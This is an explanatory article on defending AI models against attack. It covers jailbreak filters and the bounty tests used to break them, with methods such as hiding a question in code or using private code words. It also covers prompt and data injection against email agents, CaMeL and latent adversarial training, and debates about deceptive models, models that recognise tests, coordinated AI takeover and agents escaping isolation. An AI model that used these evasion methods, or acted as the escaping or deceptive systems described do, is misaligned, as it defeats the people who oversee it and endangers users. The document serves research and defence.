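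Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, with one observed example of each. The filter cut the success rate of the same jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by more than 15. In one case, the observed jailbreak encoded the harmful request in a simple letter-substitution cipher or in number codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. The average success rate over both sets of attacks was 12 percent without the copies and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 copies per jailbreak. The filter refused hardly any more ordinary messages than before.

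They also tried having a language model write text patterns to block. The patterns worked well against the jailbreaks they were based on but lost much more of their effect against the variants.

This success with copies is compatible with the result in PIPETTE, where thousands of rewordings of a few tricks gave poor protection. Peng and colleagues tested variants of jailbreaks that the filter had seen, while He and colleagues tested methods that were new to the agent. Copies can extend a repair across one kind of attack without helping much against others. A filter that has seen one cipher may well recognise another, but its training is unlikely to help it recognise a jailbreak that builds up slowly over a long conversation. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants themselves, and an attacker who could practise against the new filter would choose different ones.

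The value of the method also depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose attackers get 200 harmful answers an hour from a new jailbreak, and the developer takes eight hours to notice and repair it. By then the attackers have 1,600 answers. If they switch to a variant and the repair has cut their success rate fifteenfold, they get about 13 an hour and need another five days for the next 1,600. This is a great improvement if the answers are offensive jokes, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm.

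### Anthropic's filters under repeated attack

Anthropic has defended its Claude models with filters trained partly on many variations of known jailbreaks, and people have attacked several versions of these filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the early versions. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. To make training examples, a language model writes text for each topic in a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Other programs then translate and rephrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks.

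The filters are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a method that worked only occasionally would be much less useful.

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to seek answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent at least 3,000 hours trying, and probably closer to 4,700. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

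The exercise exposed weaknesses around the filters. A software fault let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of text) after the filter had triggered, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. Some rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points because they contained so much text.

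The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked over 95 percent of prepared jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. But the test was static and covered only chemical weapons.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a demonstration version of the filter on eight questions. Anthropic reported that four people succeeded on all eight, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filter had done very well against prepared attacks, but people who could adapt their attacks beat it in about a week.

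In further testing of this generation, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), some attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in a private code, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The filter that checked the answers did not have access to the question, so it could not decode them.

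These attacks also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate. It normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. An attacker might therefore get a wrong answer. But the second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, which suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic repaired the system by replacing the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. This increased the compute needed for filtering by half. Later versions used a lightweight filter to screen every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. In the version for everyday use, the lightweight filter is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The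 two filters tend to make different mistakes, which is desirable in layered defences.

In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Filtering cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
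| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Everyday version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 breaks in the previous generation were universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours on average to find. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. Paid testers found none in either of the later versions, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the everyday one.

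The cost savings are clear, but the security gain from one version to the next is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts on the everyday version would have produced about four breaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions combined, which had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

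Paid testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The everyday version may also have universal jailbreaks that testers haven't found.

### Which repairs carry over

Repairs seem to carry over best to new attacks when they remove something that many attacks depend on. Another thousand examples of coded answers would have trained Anthropic's old answer filter to recognise those codes, but giving it the question as well made all such codes harder to hide. Similarly, PIPETTE's check on whether an action serves the user's request applies however the attacker words the email.

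Varied training attacks probably matter at least as much. In a further experiment on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues added the parts of their defence one at a time. Training on PIPETTE's varied attacks alone cut the success rate of the unfamiliar chat-formatting attack from 46.19 to 3.57 percent. Adding the checks lowered it to 2.38 percent, and adding the word-by-word scores lowered it to 1.43 percent. The checks and scores had a larger effect on task completion, raising the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.48 to 58.10 percent.

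Developers can misjudge how varied their training attacks are, though. KataGo's developer and Tseng and colleagues trained programs on many rings, but the programs were still unprepared for the next one. A developer can check for this problem by leaving one kind of attack out of training and measuring whether resistance to it improves anyway. For instance, they might train an email agent on false claims of authority and fake to-do lists, then test it on instructions in a foreign language. If the agent resists those no better than before, it has probably learned to resist only the tricks it saw in training.

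Another useful measure is how much effort each new success takes. After nine rounds of Go, a new attacker could still win, but the program could often defend itself by searching more deeply. Anthropic's testers needed more attempts per break, and the codes they used made the model less accurate. Each round can therefore make a system safer by making attacks slower, harder or less useful, even if it never makes them impossible. How much this helps depends on whether the defender notices a slow attack in time to respond.

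## Can a defence stop attacks nobody has thought of?

Filters and adversarial training start from examples of attacks, so they protect best against similar attacks. A defender can also restrict what the system can do. An email agent with no means of sending mail can't forward anything to a stranger, however cleverly an attacker words the request.

Restrictions on what a system may do work against unknown attacks because they don't depend on recognising the attack. But someone has to choose the restrictions beforehand, and that choice can also be wrong.

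### Least privilege and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing such restrictions. Saltzer and Schroeder had already proposed the hardware check that strengthened Multics. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a university lecture on computer security, reprints the full list.

The principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. An agent that summarises mail needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An attacker who takes over an agent limited this way can only read mail and write a summary.

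Another of the principles, *fail-safe defaults*, is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Designers of large systems always forget something. A user soon complains if they forget to permit a legitimate action, but nobody may notice if they forget to forbid a dangerous one, because ordinary users never try it. The website filters that blocked last year's attack strings listed what was forbidden, and they failed in this way every year.

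Something has to enforce these rules. Anderson recommended a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a table of permissions. A table for an email assistant made of two programs might look like this:

| | Inbox | Calendar | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | read | no access | no access |
| Scheduler | no access | read, change | no access |
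| The user | read, delete | read, change | send |

Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

He showed what happens without them by looking at GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III could not itself count as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

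### Removing a class of flaw

In C and C++, programmers must prevent buffer overflows themselves. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-line example in which a program has room for 100 numbers and writes a 101st, which changes an unrelated variable next to them. An attacker who controls such a write may be able to take over the whole program.

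*Memory-safe* languages make this kind of mistake impossible in ordinary code. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects code unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely, and the finished program checks that each position it looks up in a list is within the list. Programmers who need to do something unusual must mark that part of the code as "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

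Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Because the yearly count had also fallen, the lower share is probably not just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

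Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and it found that one before release. The rate is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if nine in ten of its vulnerabilities were still undiscovered, the rate would be 2 per million lines, or one five-hundredth of the rate in the older code.

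About 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked unsafe. Vander Stoep reports that even this code seems to have fewer such bugs than the same amount of C or C++. Using Rust did not slow Google's programmers down either. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

Old code keeps its flaws, though. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes an update that fixed 216 flaws. The worst, a buffer overflow in a C++ file from 2017 that makes preview images, could let an attacker take over a phone without the user touching it. About 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent the other four-fifths of Android's vulnerabilities, such as when a program correctly follows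 a bad rule about who may read a file.

### Proving what a program can do

A mathematical proof can rule out more than one class of mistake. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its verified code has about 10,000 lines, so it comes close to the small monitor Anderson wanted.

The seL4 project has used software to check proofs of the following properties:

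- *Functional correctness.* The C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing else.
- *Binary correctness.* The machine code that runs on the processor behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- *Integrity.* An application cannot change data without authorisation.
- *Availability.* An application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.
- *Confidentiality.* An application cannot learn another's information without authorisation.

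Some properties hold only on certain types of processor or in certain configurations. The security properties also depend on how the system is set up. If an engineer gives two supposedly isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory, the integrity proof no longer protects them from each other.

A proof of functional correctness rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors without anyone having to list the attacks that might exploit them. It also avoids the limits of testing because it covers every input the specification allows.

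The proofs have assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- The roughly 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or do not overwrite the kernel.
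- For confidentiality only, information travels through channels that appear in the model. The project knows this to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

The project also admits that the part of the proof about the kernel's use of virtual memory could contain human errors. The proof is still a great improvement, because an engineer can check a short list of assumptions much more thoroughly than many thousands of lines of code.

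The project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in the boot code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's account of its own work, but the defects were where one would expect if the proofs were sound. CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, provides independent evidence. Researchers who had found bugs in every other compiler they tested spent about six years of processor time on the 2011 development version of CompCert and could not make it produce wrong code.

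### Containing the damage

Designers can also assume that some part of the system will fail, and limit the damage when it does. In one form of this, which Saltzer and Schroeder call *confinement*, a borrowed program can use your data but cannot release it.

Android's one near miss with Rust shows how containment can work against an unknown flaw. CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, had a buffer overflow. Android's memory allocator puts unusable areas called guard pages around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes before it can damage anything else. The engineers who added the guard pages did not know about this bug. The crashes also helped Google find the bug, although gaps in the crash reports slowed diagnosis.

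Containment fails if an attacker can do harm through something the rules allow, such as the approved Teams service in the EchoLeak attack. It also fails if an attacker can get around the barrier. The supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's cyberattack evaluation exchanged messages, so by Anderson's standard some of their communication bypassed the monitor.

### CaMeL, an agent that plans before it reads

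Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection with memory corruption. In both, the system keeps instructions and data in the same place, and an attacker who is only allowed to supply data ends up giving instructions. They conclude that defenders can't succeed by blocking attacks one at a time and should build a system with a clear boundary between instructions and data.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds that boundary around the language model, because nobody knows how to build it reliably inside one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its two parts, a planning model that decides what to do and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Send Anna the meeting room from Bob's latest email." CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

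1. The planning model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's latest email, extracts the room and sends it to Anna.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the name of the room. It cannot use any tools.
4. The software stores the answer with a record of where it came from. Before sending it, the software checks a policy, which might let text from Bob's email go to a colleague but not to an outsider.

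Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in Bob's email telling the agent to forward the finance director's mail. The planning model never reads the sentence, and the program has no step that forwards mail. Phrasing the order as office business or imitating the model's own reasoning, as GPT-Red did, would not change the plan.

This is why Nasr and colleagues left agents of this type out of their attacks on 12 defences. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, using both AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks and new ones generated by a program. Both kinds of attack succeeded less than 7 percent of the time on each model.

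Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much larger loss in its own tests. CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a CaMeL agent built on MiMo-v2.5. Comparisons between CaMeL and other defences should therefore use security and usefulness figures from the same setting. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without losing usefulness. If others can reproduce this, the loss comes from CaMeL's design and not from separating instructions and data.

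*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the planted text in AgentDojo sometimes replaces information the agent needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has overwritten the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay it. AgentDojo's scores for usefulness under attack can therefore make any defence look worse than it is.

### Attacks that leave the plan alone

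CaMeL stops untrusted text from changing the agent's plan, but a user's request can remove that protection. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planning model wrote a program that read the file and called whichever tool each instruction required. With the policy checks off, an attacker who could edit the file could choose which tools the agent called.

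One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation involved a similar task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed. CaMeL's designers don't count this among the threats it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted that as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that four independent systems of this type have trouble with the same few cases, and concludes that these cases are a limit of the whole approach. If the user wants the agent to obey a document, a rule based on where instructions come from can't separate the wanted instructions from the unwanted ones.

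An attacker can also supply false data instead of instructions. For example, an email might imitate the markings that separate one message from the next, so the quarantined model mistakes the attacker's account number for the supplier's. The agent then follows the correct plan but pays the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on several versions of CaMeL.

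| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict policies | 0% |

The normal policies track data as the program copies it. The strict ones also track indirect influence. If a program sends a message only when an email contains the word "urgent", the email has affected what the agent does even though none of its text was copied. The strict version stopped every attack, but the experimenters had written policies for tasks they knew. They warn that writing a complete set is much harder for real use, where nobody knows all the tasks in advance.

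The marketing email that made an agent leave a contract deadline out of its summary would probably still partly work against CaMeL. A plan to summarise the inbox has no step that marks messages as read, so the warning would stay unread. But the quarantined model writes the summary, and the attacker's text could still cause it to omit the deadline. A policy about where data may go can't prevent this, because the summary is meant to go to the user.

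### Training against attacks inside the model

All the defences described so far restrict the system around a model or the code underneath it. Casper and colleagues (2024) proposed using *latent adversarial training* to make the model itself resist attacks that nobody has found (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*).

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces an answer. These numbers are its internal, or latent, state. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a text that makes the model misbehave. Latent adversarial training leaves the text alone and changes the internal state directly. If *f* stands for the early layers and *g* for the later ones, the model's normal answer to an input *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Training repeats two steps:

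1. Find the change δ, no larger than a fixed limit ε, that makes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) as bad as possible.
2. Adjust the model so that it gives a good answer even with that change.

Searching for harmful changes to a model's internal state is easier than searching for harmful words, because a program can change a number slightly and calculate which direction makes the answer worse. Training against these changes might also protect against unknown attacks. If a cipher, a foreign language and a trick nobody has invented would all push the internal state in a similar direction, training against that push should help with all three.

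Casper and colleagues tried the method on models that classify images, classify text and write text. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both resistance to new attacks and performance on normal inputs. Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues adapted it to chat models by searching for changes that lead to a particular harmful answer. This improved resistance to jailbreaks and used much less computing power than a leading alternative. It also helped remove *backdoors*, which are harmful behaviours triggered by a secret phrase, even though the trainers didn't know the phrase.

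The trainers still had to specify the harmful answers, so this version can prepare a model for an unknown method of attack but not for an unknown harm. The limit ε is also a guess. If it is too small, real attacks may push the state further than training did, and if it is too large, the model trains on states that no text could produce. Some evidence from a related method is discouraging. Circuit Breakers also works on the internal state, disrupting it when the model starts to produce something harmful, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat it every time. Latent adversarial training is different enough that it might do better, but nothing guarantees that an attack will stay within ε, whereas CaMeL's design at least guarantees that the planning model won't read an email.

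### Spectre, an attack from outside the model

Every guarantee of this kind depends on a simplified model of the system, and attackers can use whatever the model leaves out. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is the classic example.

Fast processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results. Suppose a program stores 100 items and correctly checks that a requested position is within range before reading it. A Spectre attack could go like this:

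1. The attacker asks for many valid positions, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker asks for a position far outside the range, where a password is stored.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads part of the password, and uses its value to decide which other piece of memory to load.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but the piece of memory it loaded stays in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data.
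5. The attacker times how long it takes to read several pieces of memory. The fast one is in the cache, which reveals the value.

The program has no bugs and produces only correct results. A reviewer comparing the code with its specification would find nothing to fix, because the specification covers what the program computes but not how long each step takes. Most fast processors then in use were vulnerable to some version of the attack.

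In 1972 Anderson wrote that his approach assumed properly working hardware, and that experience with large shared systems suggested this assumption would rarely matter for security. The seL4 project was more careful and explicitly excluded timing channels from its confidentiality proof. Spectre therefore did not refute that proof, but it showed how much an attacker could learn through such a channel. The integrity proof does not depend on this exclusion, because reading a secret does not alter any data.

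False-data attacks worked against CaMeL in roughly the way Spectre worked against verified software. In both cases, the attacker got what they wanted without breaking the guarantee. Such attacks are a reason to test the assumptions behind a guarantee harder, as the seL4 project does. It runs hundreds of tests on every code change, concentrating fairly heavily on things the proof assumes, such as how the kernel manages caches. A red team attacking a system with proofs should likewise spend most of its time on the assumptions.

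### Do catastrophic risks require proof?

Williams-King and colleagues argue that formal methods, by which they mean techniques that give strict or probabilistic guarantees of safety, are essential for any system whose failure could be catastrophic. A filter that stops today's attackers may fail against a more capable one, but a theorem stays true even if the attacker is a superintelligent AI.

Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about \$30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. At the usual professional rate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, the program would have had 6,000 to 20,000. The example shows that an organisation can buy very reliable software if it cares enough. It is weaker evidence for formal methods in particular, because Williams-King and colleagues do not say that NASA used proofs to achieve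 this rate.

Nobody can prove much about how a large neural network reaches its answers. Williams-King and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the AI would propose an action together with a proof that the action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof before the action was carried out. People would then have to trust only the checker, which could be as small as Anderson's reference monitor.

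It is hard to decide what the proof should establish. The seL4 project could prove that "this application cannot write to that memory" because the statement has an exact meaning, but "this action is harmless" has no agreed definition. Even for the email agent, a rule that a summary must include everything important would need a definition of "important" that covered a contract deadline for one user and a child's school play for another. If the definition were wrong, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems people care about most involve human intentions, which are hard to formalise.

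Some researchers would have the AI keep several theories of what counts as harm and estimate how likely an action is to be harmful under each. If the estimated risk is too high, the AI could avoid the action or ask a person first. This removes the need to agree on one definition of harm, but the estimate can still be wrong if the theories or the model of the world behind it are wrong. If none of the theories covers a particular harm, the AI will estimate the risk as low and go ahead.

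The case for proof is much stronger for the barriers around an AI model than for the model's behaviour. Proving that agents in an evaluation cannot connect to the outside world does not require a theory of human intentions. If OpenAI had enforced a barrier like that, and its assumptions about the hardware and the set-up had held, the agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. The engineers would not have had to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate. But a developer can't isolate a product from its users, so this kind of barrier can't stop a model from harming them with bad advice.

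## What changes when the first failure cannot be undone?

Every safeguard described so far lets some failures through. A developer can usually fix the cause and continue, but only if the developer and the means of repair survive the failure. The *first critical try* is the first time a failure would be unrecoverable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people will face such an occasion if they build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. If it turned against them and won, nobody would be left to study what went wrong. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he explains the difficulty with examples from older fields, including space probes, which engineers cannot repair in person.

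### Two lost spacecraft

NASA's lander Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected something to go wrong after launch, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

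The radio link had made many software faults repairable, but not a fault in the link itself. Similarly, an AI developer can retrain or switch off a faulty model as long as the developer controls the computers it runs on and can tell that something is wrong. If a model copied itself elsewhere, or convinced the developer that nothing was wrong, the failure itself would prevent the developer from repairing it.

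Mars Observer, which cost \$813 million, failed in a different way. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth, although it understood the chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber.

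Two failures chosen to illustrate an argument are poor evidence of how often first attempts fail. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's post gave figures for *cubesats*, small satellites built from standard parts, sometimes by students. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or stopped communicating within days. The share later fell to around 20 percent, which the commenter thinks was mostly because companies launched many copies of one design and universities bought parts that had already flown. If so, the failure rate fell largely because each launch was less of a first attempt.

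### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's argument about AI runs as follows:

1. People learn from a failure only if somebody survives it and can still change the system.
2. Developers therefore have to experiment on AI systems that could not do irreparable harm if an experiment went wrong.
3. A superintelligence in use would differ from all those systems in at least one respect: it could defeat its makers if it tried. If it reasons well, it will know this.
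4. Some failure modes may depend on that difference, so they would first appear when nobody could repair them.

Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Both an honest person and a thief hoping to be given the billion would return the ten dollars. A larger loan would be a better test, but the lender would have to risk the full billion to find out how the borrower handles it.

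Developers can try to trigger such failures early, for example by giving a weak model a fake opportunity to escape. Yudkowsky expects this to help only if they guess which failures to look for, produce them in a weak system, and find repairs that still work in a strong one. He does not think the problem is insoluble in principle. In a 2022 list of arguments, he wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

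Gradual progress does not by itself remove the difficulty. Another commenter on the 2026 post imagines physicists who fear that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. They gain nothing by first setting off a bomb a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, unless they know of a warning sign that the smaller explosions would produce.

### A model of hidden failure modes

An invented example can show how hidden failure modes limit the value of testing. Suppose a developer expects a new system to have five serious failure modes. Tests can reveal four of them, and the fifth appears only at full stakes. In each round, a red team finds half of the visible ones that are left, and the developer repairs them without creating new ones. After *k* rounds, the expected number left is

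4 × (1/2)^*k* + 1.

The actual number of failure modes left may be higher or lower than the expected number, *m*. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, the chance that none are left is e^(−*m*). In the example, the first try avoids failure only if none are left.

| Rounds of testing | Expected failure modes left | Chance of a clean first try |
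|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.125 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.004 | 36.6% |
| No limit | 1 | 36.8% |

The first five rounds multiply the chance of a clean first try by almost fifty. The next five add only about four percentage points, and no number of rounds raises the chance above 37 percent.

The developer could not detect this ceiling from the test results, because by the tenth round the red team would find almost nothing whether or not a hidden failure mode existed. Statistical bounds on the failure rate would not help either, since they hold only if later use resembles the tests.

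If the failure is survivable, the hidden mode is much less of a problem. The first release still goes wrong about two times in three, but after the hidden mode appears once, the developer repairs it and the next release is free of it. A company that plans to sell its product for ten years might reasonably accept those odds, but a first critical try leaves no chance to release a repaired version.

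The model overstates the risk in one respect, because a failure mode that exists may never be triggered, and understates it in another, because real repairs sometimes introduce new flaws.

### How much carries over from weaker systems?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's earlier list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). (*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.) He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often blurs this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects that claim and gives several reasons for expecting to learn a lot:

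- Researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures, and they have goals for understanding models' internal workings that they have not yet met.
- Developers need not jump from a weak system to a strong one. They can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase.
- Training rewards impressive work, so it selects against models that hide what they can do. Developers should therefore meet somewhat less capable systems before they meet the most dangerous ones.
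- AI systems will probably be able to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous.

Christiano also answers the worry that a deceptive model would hide all its other faults. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance, then move on to the other faults once they have solved it. If they can't solve it, deception is fatal by itself, so the other faults don't change the outcome.

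Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He also points out that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In 2026, commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued over whether Christiano and others had understood him. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found the critics' remarks reasonable and thought "it's got to be a quantitative disagreement about how much transfer" there is from weaker systems to the dangerous one. He added that the post contains no argument that could settle how much there is.

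One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*, and that some critics had replied as if it were whether they would learn *anything*. For example, NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without those lessons, but it still failed.

The same defender agreed that the question is how the numbers compare, so Greenblatt's point is still valid. The space probes prove that a well-prepared team can learn too little, but they don't show how much developers will learn from one AI model about the next.

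In the invented example, transfer determines how many of the five failure modes testing can reveal. The table keeps the total at five and varies how many are hidden.

| Hidden failure modes expected | Chance of a clean first try after five rounds | Highest chance that any amount of testing could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 61% |
| 1 | 32% | 37% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |

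Two people can accept every step of Yudkowsky's argument and run the same tests, yet still disagree about the chance that a defence works the first time. If an optimist expects 0.1 hidden failure modes and a pessimist expects three, their estimates of that chance can differ more than fifteenfold.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs war games about advanced AI at the AI Futures Project, gave reasons for expecting little transfer. Developers usually change several things at once between models. A capable model can also recognise a test. Kokotajlo compares this to a spacecraft whose software contains a hidden switch that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. Even a model that never set out to deceive anyone might change its mind after working for a long time among thousands of copies of itself and encountering ideas that no test had included.

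For each serious failure mode discovered in a new model, developers could check whether tests on its predecessor would have revealed it. If such tests would nearly always have done so over many generations of models, pessimists should become less pessimistic. But no model in that record could have defeated its developers, so the record can't include the change Yudkowsky worries about most, which is the arrival of a model that can.

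### Which situations are critical?

A try can be irreversible without being dangerous. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. You would not get a second try if the water contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People have also managed difficult things at the first attempt, such as the Moon landing, by practising in conditions less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes a related point about its third main example, the fall of France in 1940. The French could not refight the war after losing it, but Germany also had only one try at its invasion and succeeded.

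Carlsmith therefore asks when AI systems would first have a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's survival would depend on what the systems chose to do. He distinguishes four situations, which call for different precautions.

| Who could take over | Condition | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
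| A single AI system | It needs no help from other AI systems | Keep power widely distributed and keep improving defences |
| Several systems acting together | They are able to coordinate | Depend less on AI systems to restrain one another, and block their means of coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | All seek power at about the same time, for example during a war | Very hard, because blocking coordination is not enough |
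| Several systems acting separately over a long time | People fail to correct one case before the next | Notice and correct each case early |

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single AI system from gaining this advantage, and should try. But they may need other powerful AI systems to do it, for example to defend a network against an AI attacker. Those systems might then have a decisive advantage together even if none had it alone. He expects that preventing AI systems from coordinating could be an important defence when they are somewhat more capable than people, but difficult when they are much more capable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another.

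Yudkowsky replies to such plans that a scheme for balancing AI systems against one another must itself work the first time. This is a fair description of the final stage, but the plans are still useful, because a company that postpones the critical try by five years has five more years in which its failures are survivable.

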